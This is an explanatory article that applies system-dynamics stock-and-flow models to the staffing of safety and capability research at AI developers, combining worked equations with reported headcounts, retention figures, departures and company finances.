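# Stock-and-flow models of safety and capability research staffing in AI developers

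## Stocks, flows and feedback loops, and how they apply to an AI developer

A stock-and-flow model describes an organisation by the quantities that accumulate in it, called stocks, and the rates at which they rise and fall, called flows. At an AI developer such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, the stocks include the researchers who make AI systems more capable, the researchers who try to make them safe, and the money that pays for both groups. The flows include hires and resignations. Such a model can help to work out how a staffing decision made today changes the conditions managers will face when they decide again in a year or two, and whether a company's safety effort is likely to keep pace with the rest of its research.

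These models use system dynamics, a simulation method that the engineer Jay Forrester began developing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1950s.

### Origin of the method

During the Second World War, Forrester worked on feedback control mechanisms that steered radar antennae and gun mounts. He later led the building of an early digital computer, and in 1956 he moved to MIT's new management school.

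Forrester's first problem there was about hiring. In *The beginning of system dynamics*, which McKinsey Quarterly adapted from a 1989 speech, he recalls managers at General Electric who could not explain why their household appliance plants sometimes worked three or four shifts and a few years later laid off half their staff. Forrester did not find the business cycle an entirely convincing explanation. He found out how the company made its hiring and inventory decisions, then headed the columns of a notebook page with inventories, employees and orders. From one week's numbers and the company's rules, he worked out how many people it would hire the following week, then repeated the calculation with the new numbers. The exercise showed that employment could rise and fall even if incoming orders stayed constant. According to the System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of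 System Dynamics*, the plants were in Kentucky and the cycle lasted about three years.

Computers soon replaced pencil-and-paper simulation. Richard Bennett wrote the first system dynamics language, SIMPLE, in 1958, and Phyllis Fox and Alexander Pugh followed with DYNAMO a year later. In 1961 Forrester published *Industrial Dynamics*, which Lane (2022), in *Fons et origo*, calls the field's founding work. Around the same time he joined the board of the Digital Equipment Corporation and modelled high-technology companies to understand why they often grow to a certain size and then stagnate or fail. That work extended the method beyond things like inventories to matters such as how managers set goals. Later models covered cities and the world economy, including the one behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), whose conclusions critics have long disputed.

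### Loops, diagrams and equations

A stock is a quantity that accumulates and that someone could count at a single moment, such as the number of safety researchers on 1 January. A flow is the rate at which a stock fills or drains, so its unit always includes time, as in researchers per year. A feedback loop forms when a stock influences its own flows. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, as when interest increases a bank balance and the larger balance earns more interest. A balancing loop counteracts a change, as when a thermostat switches off the heating in a warm room.

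Most loops in an organisation also contain a delay between a cause and its effect. A company that approves a new research post may wait many months for a productive researcher to fill it. Delays can make a balancing loop oscillate. Suppose a factory's managers see inventories running low and hire workers. Output rises only gradually, so they keep hiring, and by the time inventories have recovered they have more workers than they need and start laying people off.

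*What is System Dynamics Modeling?* (Naugle, Langarudi and Clancy, 2023) proposes five defining features for the method: causal feedback, a central role for accumulations and delays, equations, continuous time, and an analysis that traces behaviour back to the feedback loops. It adds that every loop must contain at least one stock. Without a stock, which takes time to change, a quantity would have to take several values at the same instant. The model treats time as continuous, but the computer simulates it in short steps. At each step, it calculates the flows from the current stocks, multiplies each flow by the length of the step, and adjusts the stocks by the result.

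Modellers often start with a causal loop diagram, which consists only of words and arrows. A plus sign on an arrow means that the second quantity moves in the same direction as the first, and a minus sign means that it moves in the opposite direction. In *A system dynamics glossary*, Ford (2019) classifies a loop by multiplying the signs around it. A positive product means the loop is reinforcing, and a negative product means it is balancing. Klu, Sethi and colleagues (2023), in *SDGym*, describe such a diagram as qualitative and a stock-and-flow model as quantitative. The diagram shows the direction of each influence, but calculating how large an effect is or when it arrives requires a model with an equation and a unit for every quantity.

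Causal loop diagrams can also mislead. Richardson's *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited* gives the example of an epidemic in which nobody recovers. An arrow runs from the infection rate to the number of sick people, and its label means that the two change in the same direction. Late in the epidemic the infection rate falls, yet the number of sick people keeps rising, because each new infection still adds to it. Every loop has at least one arrow with this problem, since every loop contains a stock. Richardson suggests reading the arrow into a stock as "adds to" or "subtracts from", or drawing the stocks and flows explicitly.

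People also get this wrong without a diagram. *All models are wrong* (Sterman, 2002) reports a test in which MIT graduate students saw the rates of water entering and leaving a bathtub and had to sketch the water level. Only 36% succeeded. In an easier task, 172 subjects at MIT's business school looked at a graph of people entering and leaving a department store. About 94% could find the minute when most people entered, but only 42% could find the minute when the store was fullest, which is when departures overtake arrivals. Reading a drop in safety hiring as a drop in safety staff is the same mistake.

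### A worked example with one stock

Imagine a developer with 100 safety researchers that hires 30 more each year and loses 20% of its safety researchers each year. These numbers are invented for illustration. Write $S$ for the number of safety researchers, $h$ for hires per year and $a$ for the departure rate, here 0.2 per year. The stock then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = h - aS.$$

Both terms on the right are in researchers per year. The second contains a balancing loop, because a larger staff means more departures, which reduce the staff.

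In monthly steps, the first month brings 2.5 hires and about 1.7 departures, which leaves 100.8 researchers. (Fractions are harmless here, as in any average.) The second month's departures are slightly higher because the staff is slightly larger, so the gain is slightly smaller. The exact solution in continuous time, starting from $S_0$ researchers, is

$$S(t) = \frac{h}{a} + \left(S_0 - \frac{h}{a}\right)e^{-at}.$$

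With the numbers above, this becomes $150 - 50e^{-0.2t}$. The staff reaches about 109 after one year and 132 after five, and settles at 150, where 30 hires a year exactly replace 30 departures. Monthly steps give nearly the same figures. Yearly steps give 110 and 134 because they ignore changes within each year, including departures among people hired that year.

The final level, $h/a$, depends on hires divided by the departure rate. The speed of approach depends on the departure rate alone, since only $a$ appears in the exponent. The gap between the current staff and the final level halves every $\ln 2/a$ years, or about 3.5 years in this case, however many people the company hires. Changing one number at a time shows the difference:

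| Hires per year | Departure rate | Staff after 1 year | Staff after 5 years | Final level | Years to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20% | 109 | 132 | 150 | 3.5 |
| 25 | 20% | 105 | 116 | 125 | 3.5 |
| 60 | 20% | 136 | 226 | 300 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 10% | 119 | 179 | 300 | 6.9 |

Cutting hires from 30 to 25 still leaves a growing staff, the case Sterman's students found hard. In the last two rows, doubling the hires and halving the departure rate lead to the same eventual staff of 300 researchers, but after five years the company that doubled its hiring is ahead by nearly 50 people. Better retention raises headcount more slowly because the people it keeps would otherwise have left gradually, over many years.

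Little's law, which Ford includes in the glossary, gives a quick check on the figure of 150. It states that a stock in equilibrium equals the flow through it multiplied by the average time spent in it. At a departure rate of 20% a year, the average researcher stays five years, and 30 hires a year times five years is 150 researchers. The law in this form assumes perfect mixing, meaning that someone hired last month is as likely to leave as a veteran, which is a strong assumption about a research group. The example also leaves out training and holds hiring constant whatever happens elsewhere in the company. It cannot produce anything like General Electric's three-year cycle, because it has only one stock and a model of this type needs at least two, such as inventories and employees, to oscillate.

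### Capability research and safety research

To use the equation for a real company, someone has to decide who counts as a safety researcher. Capability research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more, such as write better code or carry out longer tasks. Safety research is work meant to find, understand and reduce the harm that AI systems could do. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes a similar test, under which a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The paper argues that many safety researchers would probably accept this definition, yet people in the field often treat work that meets it as marginal or as something else.

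The two kinds of research also need different evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts mainstream AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do, with alignment research, which has to show what a system cannot be made to do, even by people who try. (Alignment is the part of safety research concerned with making AI systems act as intended.) A test score of 99.9% is good news for a capability team, but a safety team learns more from the 0.1% of cases that failed. This probably affects how managers divide staff, since a capability team can point to a higher score while a safety team's best result may be that nothing went wrong.

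A single project often advances both safety and capabilities. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted 80 papers that three leading companies published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches to safety. One approach was to find better ways of using human feedback in training when people struggle to judge a model's output, which can plausibly make a model more useful as well as safer. *Defining alignment research* gives further examples. AI critics that find errors in training data help people supervise a model and also improve the data. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, lets researchers inspect its reasoning but can also help them get more capable behaviour from it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, kept some of its theoretical work secret because it thought the work might advance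 capabilities.

Job titles do not settle whether a post is safety or capabilities work. Remmelt, a critic of the AI companies, complained to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours about jobs on its list. It removed one, a software engineering post on a "human data" team, because the job looked potentially more focused on capabilities than it had in the original advertisement. The line between safety and security is also unclear. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) notes that the *International AI Safety Report* counts protection against malicious use as part of safety, although the safety and cybersecurity research communities developed separately. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks trends in AI research, found no authoritative definition of safety research, so it wrote its own.

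The definition of safety work can change a count of safety staff more than years of hiring. Another invented company has 2,000 employees, including 100 in long-term safety research, 60 in release testing (safety work tied to a particular model launch) and 90 in security and misuse prevention. Its safety share of staff is 5%, 8% or 12.5%, depending on whether the count includes the first group, the first two or all three. If the company moved its security group into the safety department, an outside observer might record a one-day increase of 90 safety staff even though nobody had joined the company.

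### Five loops in an AI developer

Hiring was a fixed number in the worked example, but real developers adjust it in response to revenue, accidents, deadlines and rivals, and each of these responses can create a feedback loop.

The most familiar feedback loop is growth, in which better models bring in money that pays for more research and still better models. A report from RAND, a US policy research organisation, places this cycle of capability, deployment and reinvestment at the centre of lasting economic dominance. Incidents work in the other direction, because a harmful failure draws people and money into safety work, which makes failures rarer until attention drifts elsewhere. Release deadlines pull researchers from long-term work into release testing, so the company has fewer new safety methods ready for its next launch and needs even more last-minute testing. AI labour adds a loop in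 which better models take over part of both capability and safety research, which speeds up the development of their successors. Competition links developers, since one company's faster progress gives its rivals a reason to move labour from safety to capabilities, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, and their progress then puts the same pressure on the first company.

A diagram of feedback loops does not show how strong the loops are. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) discusses the loop in which better AI makes research more productive, which in turn improves AI, and notes that "the existence of a feedback structure supplies no growth law by itself". Better performance on general tasks may not help with the research tasks that hold up development, and shortages of computing power, data or time for experiments may slow the loop.

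The strengths of feedback loops have to come from calibration, which means choosing a model's numbers so that its output fits measured data. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published, calibrated model of safety staffing in AI developers. The closest work divides up computing power or money instead of staff. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) both split a growing supply of computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. The second takes its numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and finds that halving the computing power for capability research delays the end of the scenario by only 4.1 months. The delay is short partly because the model assumes diminishing returns, so half the computing power still leaves about 71% of the research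 capacity. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), simulated companies divide a budget between research and development, safety and product, and each unit of safety spending achieves less as a company's safety improves.

A company can redirect computing power much faster than it can build up a staff. In the baseline of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 18 months pass between AI that automates coding and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In that time, the safety staff in the worked example grows from 100 to 113, or to 152 if the company doubles its hiring on the first day.

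## How safety researchers are recruited, trained and lost

The worked example counts a researcher hired last week the same as one with five years' experience. Newcomers have to learn how the company's models behave, how to run experiments on them and when to distrust a reassuring result, and they learn much of this from colleagues. A more useful model has separate stocks for trainees and experienced researchers.

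### Trainees and experienced researchers

The staffing chain begins with applicants. Advertised posts attract them, and hires, rejections and withdrawals reduce their number. When a company has more suitable applicants than posts, their supply does not limit hiring, so the model can start from the number of hires per year, $h$. Outside training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with established researchers, add to the supply and do part of the training before hiring.

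New hires become trainees, $J$. After an average of $\theta$ years they become experienced researchers, $E$, who leave at the rate $a$. The stocks change at the rates

$$\frac{dJ}{dt} = h - \frac{J}{\theta}, \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = \frac{J}{\theta} - aE.$$

The term $J/\theta$ appears in both equations with opposite signs because everyone who finishes training leaves one stock and enters the other. Total headcount changes only through hires and departures.

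Now suppose that the company grows steadily, so that both stocks rise at the same proportional rate $g$. Then $dE/dt$ equals $gE$, the second equation becomes $gE = J/\theta - aE$, and rearranging gives

$$\frac{J}{E} = \theta(g + a).$$

The ratio of trainees to experienced researchers therefore rises with the training time, the growth rate and the departure rate. For example, training might take 1.5 years and the departure rate might be 0.15 a year. Because $g$ is a continuous rate, growth of 20% a year means $g = \ln 1.2$, or about 0.18, and doubling every year means $g = \ln 2$, or about 0.69.

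| Growth of total staff | Trainees per experienced researcher | Experienced share of staff | Hires per year for every 100 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 82% | 12 |
| 20% a year | 0.50 | 67% | 28 |
| Doubling every year | 1.26 | 44% | 76 |

AI developers have grown at the rate in the last row. The Information reported that OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 by late that year, while Anthropic grew from 85 to 300. Those figures cover all staff, and the safety teams may have grown faster or slower. If a safety team sustained Anthropic's 3.5-fold growth, only about 32% of its researchers would be experienced under the same assumptions.

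The share of experienced staff takes time to adjust when growth speeds up. If a company that has grown by 20% a year starts doubling every year, that share would fall from 67% to 49% after one year and 45% after two.

In this model, nobody leaves during training. Allowing trainees to quit would not change the ratio, since the derivation uses only the equation for experienced researchers, but the company would have to hire more people to grow at the same rate. Hiring experienced researchers does change the ratio. If $m$ is the net number who arrive each year from other employers or from capability work (negative if more go the other way), the ratio becomes $\theta(g + a - m/E)$. A company can therefore grow quickly and keep an experienced staff if it can find enough people trained elsewhere.

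### Limited time for mentoring

The table assumes that training takes 1.5 years however many trainees there are. In practice an experienced researcher has a limited number of hours for teaching. Suppose that each one can properly mentor $k$ trainees, and that with more than that, training slows in proportion:

$$\theta = \theta_0 \max\left(1, \frac{J}{kE}\right),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the training time with full mentoring. Once there are more than $kE$ trainees, the number who finish each year is $J/\theta = kE/\theta_0$. The number of trainees has dropped out of the expression, so extra hires no longer produce experienced researchers any faster. They only lengthen everyone's training.

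In that situation the experienced staff grows at the rate $k/\theta_0 - a$. With one trainee per mentor ($k = 1$) and the earlier numbers, the rate is 0.52, which compounds to about 68% a year. If two experienced researchers share each trainee ($k = 0.5$), the rate falls to 0.18, or about 20% a year. A company can increase its headcount faster than this, but it can increase its experienced staff faster only by hiring experienced people from elsewhere.

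In an example with invented numbers, a company has 100 safety researchers, 67 of them experienced, and that staff has been growing by 20% a year. The company then starts doubling the total every year and has 800 safety researchers after three years. If training time stayed fixed, 355 of them would be experienced. If each mentor could take only one trainee, a limit reached after about 11 months, only 276 would be experienced, and the average training time would rise from 1.5 years to nearly 3. An outsider who counted only staff would see no difference between the two cases. A real limit would probably set in gradually.

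Mentoring also creates a reinforcing loop, in which experienced researchers train newcomers who later train others. This makes departures more damaging, because when a company is at its mentoring limit, each experienced researcher who leaves also reduces its training capacity by about two-thirds of a researcher per year ($k/\theta_0$, with $k = 1$).

### Counts of safety researchers

Applying the model requires knowing how many safety researchers the companies employ, and public estimates differ more than tenfold. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), by Stephen McAleese, counts technical safety researchers worldwide in full-time equivalents. McAleese listed 70 organisations and made what he calls an intuitive guess at the staff of each, after looking at its team page, LinkedIn and research output. The 67 organisations still active had 604 full-time equivalents. Anthropic had 40,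 Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, together 14% of the total. For these companies he tried to include only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability.

McAleese also fitted an exponential curve to the data and found growth of 21% a year. This rate cannot be used as $g$ in the staffing model because, as he explained to a commenter, the spreadsheet gives each organisation its present staff for every year since its founding. It lists DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in both 2010 and 2025, for example, so the curve reflects the founding of new organisations but not hiring at existing ones. His earlier estimate of about 300 researchers in 2022 suggests that the number doubled in three years, growing about 26% a year, but the newer list includes organisations that the older one left out.

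Other commenters thought the total was too low. One put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people. Another noticed that McAleese had raised his figures for past years, including the 2016 figure, which rose from fewer than 50 researchers to more than 100. Extrapolating from the revisions, this commenter suggested that he was probably still missing people and that the true number might be 50% to 100% above the estimate. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from a change in method, because the old version assumed that each organisation had grown from one person, which gave smaller numbers for early years. He agreed that he could be underestimating Anthropic and DeepMind, which had grown quickly, and that he would miss employees who spend only some of their time on safety.

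In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) gives what she calls a "rough estimate" of the number of safety staff at AI developers. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she found about 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of staff. Around 200 of the 373 worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Mentat objects that the count does not define safety work.

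McAleese counts 15 safety researchers at OpenAI, and Olson counts about 200. The counts are less than a year apart, so hiring is unlikely to explain the thirteenfold difference. It is more likely that Olson included kinds of work that McAleese left out, such as release testing or the prevention of misuse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 16 people there were still working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work. This figure is close to McAleese's and refers to a similarly narrow group. Anyone using the model can choose either definition but should not mix them, for example by taking the staff from Olson and the growth from McAleese.

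*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* compares the companies by safety's share of their research output. It finds that OpenAI does better than its reputation suggests, although the companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly do. Safety's share of output can differ from its share of staff because some teams publish far more than others.

Staff counts also leave out people employed by other organisations. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. McAleese's list gives these four organisations a total of 94 full-time equivalents, more than it gives OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind combined. Only some of those people will work at OpenAI, but even ten would increase a team of 15 by about 67%, compared with 5% for a team of 200.

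### Retention and hiring

There appear to be no public figures on how long safety researchers stay, but there are some for all employees. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reports data from the venture capital firm SignalFire on the share of staff who remain after two years. If people leave at a constant annual rate $a$, that share is $e^{-2a}$, so $a$ can be calculated for each company. The last two columns of the table below combine these rates with the illustrative training time of 1.5 years.

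| Company | Remaining after two years | Departure rate per year | Average stay in years | Experienced share at 20% growth | Experienced share when doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 0.11 | 9.0 | 69% | 45% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 0.12 | 8.0 | 69% | 45% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 0.20 | 5.0 | 64% | 43% |
| Meta | 64% | 0.22 | 4.5 | 62% | 42% |

The rate of 0.15 in the earlier illustration is in the middle of this range. Differences in retention between the companies change the experienced share by at most seven percentage points, while going from 20% growth to doubling changes it by 20 or more. If the model is roughly right, a fast-growing safety team is inexperienced mainly because it is growing and only slightly because people leave. Retention matters more for how many people a company needs to hire and for whether it loses people it cannot easily replace.

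The average stays are extrapolations, because Anthropic was founded in 2021 and nobody has worked there for nine years. The assumption of a constant departure rate is also doubtful where pay depends on staying until a certain date. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 over fears about AI, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had resigned two months before any of his equity would have vested, or become his to keep. If other employees wait for their equity to vest, departures will be rare just before a vesting date and cluster after it, and a two-year retention figure will depend partly on the vesting schedule.

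Fortune (2026) reports a different measure from the firm Zeki Data, the ratio of arrivals to departures among research and advanced engineering staff. At DeepMind it fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. For 2025 it was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. In the two-stock model with the illustrative numbers, staff slightly more than doubles every year at a steady ratio of 12 and grows about 11% a year at a steady ratio of 2. The experienced share would be 43% in the first case and 72% in the second, so a falling ratio can also be a sign of a maturing staff. DeepMind's starting figure may be unusual because Google merged its Brain research team with DeepMind that quarter, and a merger can appear in the data as hiring.

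The two data sets do not fit together well. At the departure rate of 0.11 implied by SignalFire's figure, a company that hired 22 people for each one who left would grow about tenfold in a year, three times as fast as Anthropic grew in 2023. Anthropic's researchers may leave less often than its other employees, or Zeki may miss some departures.

Even a complete list of safety job advertisements would not give the hiring rate $h$, because a single advertisement may lead to one hire, ten or none, as Denain and Hutcheson (2026) point out in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* They classified the open roles at leading developers in early March 2026 but did not separate safety from other research. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, against 31% and 28% for sales and related work. OpenAI's 21 chip-design roles were 3% of its listings,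 which implies about 700 listings in all and about 50 in research.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in October 2026 and wrote that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company." Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the remark from a TechCrunch report. It suggests how new OpenAI's staff is. In a steadily growing organisation where everyone is equally likely to leave, the share of staff who have been there longer than $T$ years is $e^{-(g+a)T}$, where $g$ is the continuous growth rate and $a$ is the departure rate. With OpenAI's departure rate of 0.20 and a staff that doubles every year, only 4% would have been there longer than Robinson. At 20% annual growth the figure would be 26%, and his description would be hard to justify.

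### Losses, moves and reorganisations

Resignations, transfers and reorganisations affect different flows in the model, and some affect none. News reports about safety teams tend to describe them all as signs of a shrinking safety effort.

When an experienced researcher leaves the company, $E$ falls by one. The largest reported loss of this kind was at OpenAI in 2024. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the "superalignment" team on controlling AI far more capable than people, resigned in May. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Others followed, including the co-founder John Schulman. Kokotajlo told Goldman that of about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety, 16 remained by August, and described those who left as "individually giving up". OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

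If nobody joined the group in those eight months, the fall from 30 to 16 corresponds to a departure rate of about 0.94 a year, more than four times the rate for OpenAI as a whole based on SignalFire's data. The headcounts are one former employee's estimates, and he had himself left in April. The group was also small, and the period followed the board's removal and reinstatement of the chief executive, Sam Altman, so the rate would be a poor guess for an ordinary year. Still, the example shows how long it takes to replace lost staff with trained researchers. If OpenAI had hired 14 trainees the next day, the headcount would have returned to 30 at once, but with a training time of 1.5 years, only about nine of them would have finished training 18 months later.

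Miles Brundage, whose team worked on policies to help the company and society prepare for more capable AI, left OpenAI in October 2024 (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). In February 2026, according to The Decoder, Mrinank Sharma left his post as head of safeguards research at Anthropic and wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". That month CNN (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive after she opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a colleague, an allegation she called false, and denied that the firing was linked to the issues she had raised.

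In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." In the same article, Balesni says he believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The resignation of David Robinson, a safety leader at OpenAI, became public within days of the first reports about the dismissals, though TechCrunch reported no connection between the two. Robinson had led the reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken'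 tech culture*, that the company's "culture is broken". OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

Researchers cannot estimate the departure rate from a list of publicised departures, because reporters cover well-known people who leave in protest and seldom cover those who quietly change jobs or join. How unusual the three October dismissals were depends on the size of the safety staff. At a departure rate of 0.20 per year, a staff of 200 loses about 40 people a year, so three more would be a small increase. A staff of 15 loses about three people a year, so the dismissals would equal a year of normal turnover.

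Dismissals may also affect the people who remain. In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and unsure how far they may work with outside experts. If this fear drives others away, departures raise the departure rate, adding a reinforcing loop to the model. The letter's signatories have an obvious stake in the dispute, and nobody has published data on whether resignations rose afterwards.

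Before joining OpenAI, Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research. OpenAI gained three experienced researchers without having to train them, which is a positive $m$ in the model. Their previous employers lost the same number, so the total number of safety researchers did not change. Forecasts that add up hiring at several companies will overstate the growth of the field if they count such moves between employers as new people. Researchers can also move back. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines who returned to OpenAI, one of several researchers whom rivals hired from each other that summer.

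Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew more attention than most departures from safety teams, but he had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). PBS adds that he had spent three years in research at Anthropic and OpenAI. His departure reduced the capability staff by one and left the number of safety researchers unchanged, which very slightly raised safety's share of Anthropic's staff. Transfers of safety researchers to capability teams rarely make the news, but they lower that share, because $E$ falls while total staff stays the same.

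A company can also close a team without losing any staff. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI disputed the report, saying the team still existed and had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety. Neither side disputed that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for the separate areas, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

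If those people do the same work as before, $h$, $J$, $E$ and $a$ are unchanged, whichever account is right. The reorganisation could still have effects that would not show up in a headcount. Trainees may have lost their mentors, and staff now in larger teams may spend part of their week on other duties, which amounts to a partial transfer out of safety work. Constantin's concern was that no single team still had an overview of all the risks.

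The superalignment team's closure in 2024 combined several of these changes. Some members left OpenAI, while others moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. The loss to safety research was therefore smaller than the whole team, but it may have been larger than the number of resignations, because some of those who moved may have had less time for safety. In July 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president. Heidecke's exit counts as one departure, and the merger by itself moved nobody out of safety work. But in a merged department, a researcher can switch from a safety project to a capability project without changing manager or job title, and an outside observer would have no way of noticing.

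## How growth in capability spending affects the size of the safety staff

In the staffing model, the growth rate $g$ was an input. In a real company, $g$ depends on the growth loop, in which better models attract revenue and investment that pay for more staff and computing power (compute). This loop may also enlarge the safety staff, depending on how the company allocates resources to safety.

### From better models to a larger staff

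Revenue was already growing fast in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025), OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $5 billion to $13 billion between January and August, and Anthropic's from $1 billion to $5 billion in seven months. (Annualised revenue is recent income extrapolated to a full year.)

Much more detail on Anthropic became public in autumn 2026, when the company filed for an IPO. The figures below for revenue, personnel and employees come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), and those for purchase commitments come from Deutscher's *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (2026).

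| Anthropic | Earlier | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of the year | $1.16 billion (2025) | $16.3 billion (2026) | 14-fold in a year |
| Personnel costs, first half of the year | $0.54 billion (2025) | $3.15 billion (2026) | 5.9-fold in a year |
| Employees | 940 (end of 2024) | 5,300 (30 September 2026) | 5.6-fold in 21 months, or 2.7-fold a year |
| Purchase commitments | $55 billion (end of 2025) | $314 billion (third quarter of 2026) | 5.7-fold in nine months |

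Headcount grew much more slowly than spending. If headcount rose 2.7-fold in the year that personnel costs rose 5.9-fold, the average cost per employee roughly doubled, mostly through stock compensation.

Other developers have grown at similar rates. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite estimates that total staff at leading developers doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026*. Meeting that target would also mean roughly doubling its staff at an annual rate. Such counts are approximate. Epoch AI, which built its *AI companies* database from company statements and press reports, warns that no single figure in the database is completely reliable and that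 companies may not count staff in the same way.

AI developers spend more on compute than on staff. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly three times its personnel costs. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year.

Anthropic gets far more cash from investors than from customers. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company's operations brought in $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, while a single funding round in May raised $65 billion. The company held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), filed in November, proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise a further $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

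Given reserves of that size, salaries are unlikely to limit the size of Anthropic's safety staff. Even at $2 million a year each, 100 more safety researchers would cost $200 million a year, less than 0.2% of the cash the company held. The supply of suitable people, mentors' time, compute for experiments and managers' priorities are more plausible limits.

### When the loop sustains itself

A loop can reinforce growth without making it accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues derive the condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no outside increase in researchers, compute or other inputs. They describe each link by an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives its strength. When economic feedback is included, acceleration sustains itself if

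$$L_{\text{research}} + L_{\text{training}} + L_{\text{experiments}} > 1.$$

In the research loop, better models help find more efficient ways to train their successors. In the other two loops, better models bring in more income, which the company spends on compute and data for training ($L_{\text{training}}$) or on compute for research ($L_{\text{experiments}}$). The condition assumes that investment rises in proportion to income.

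Cunningham and colleagues have only a rough estimate for the research loop and none for the economic loops. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They estimate that the research loop would sustain itself on its own if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by 15%. They put the actual gain at about 9%, which is probably too high because it relies on Anthropic engineers' own estimate that AI had made them four times as productive.

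The research loop has a strength of about 9/15, or 0.6, so the economic loops would have to supply at least another 0.4 to bring the total to 1. The paper estimates that capability responds to training compute with an elasticity of about 6.5. If data and research compute contributed nothing, the training loop would reach 0.4 once an extra index point raised a company's budget by about 6%, since $0.06 \times 6.5 \approx 0.4$.

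Anthropic's revenue has grown by far more than 6% per index point. But the company was also hiring sales staff, and customers were still learning to use existing models, so the growth does not measure the effect of capability alone. The loop may also be slow. According to the paper, larger economic loops should take longer than the research loop, and Deutscher says Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead.

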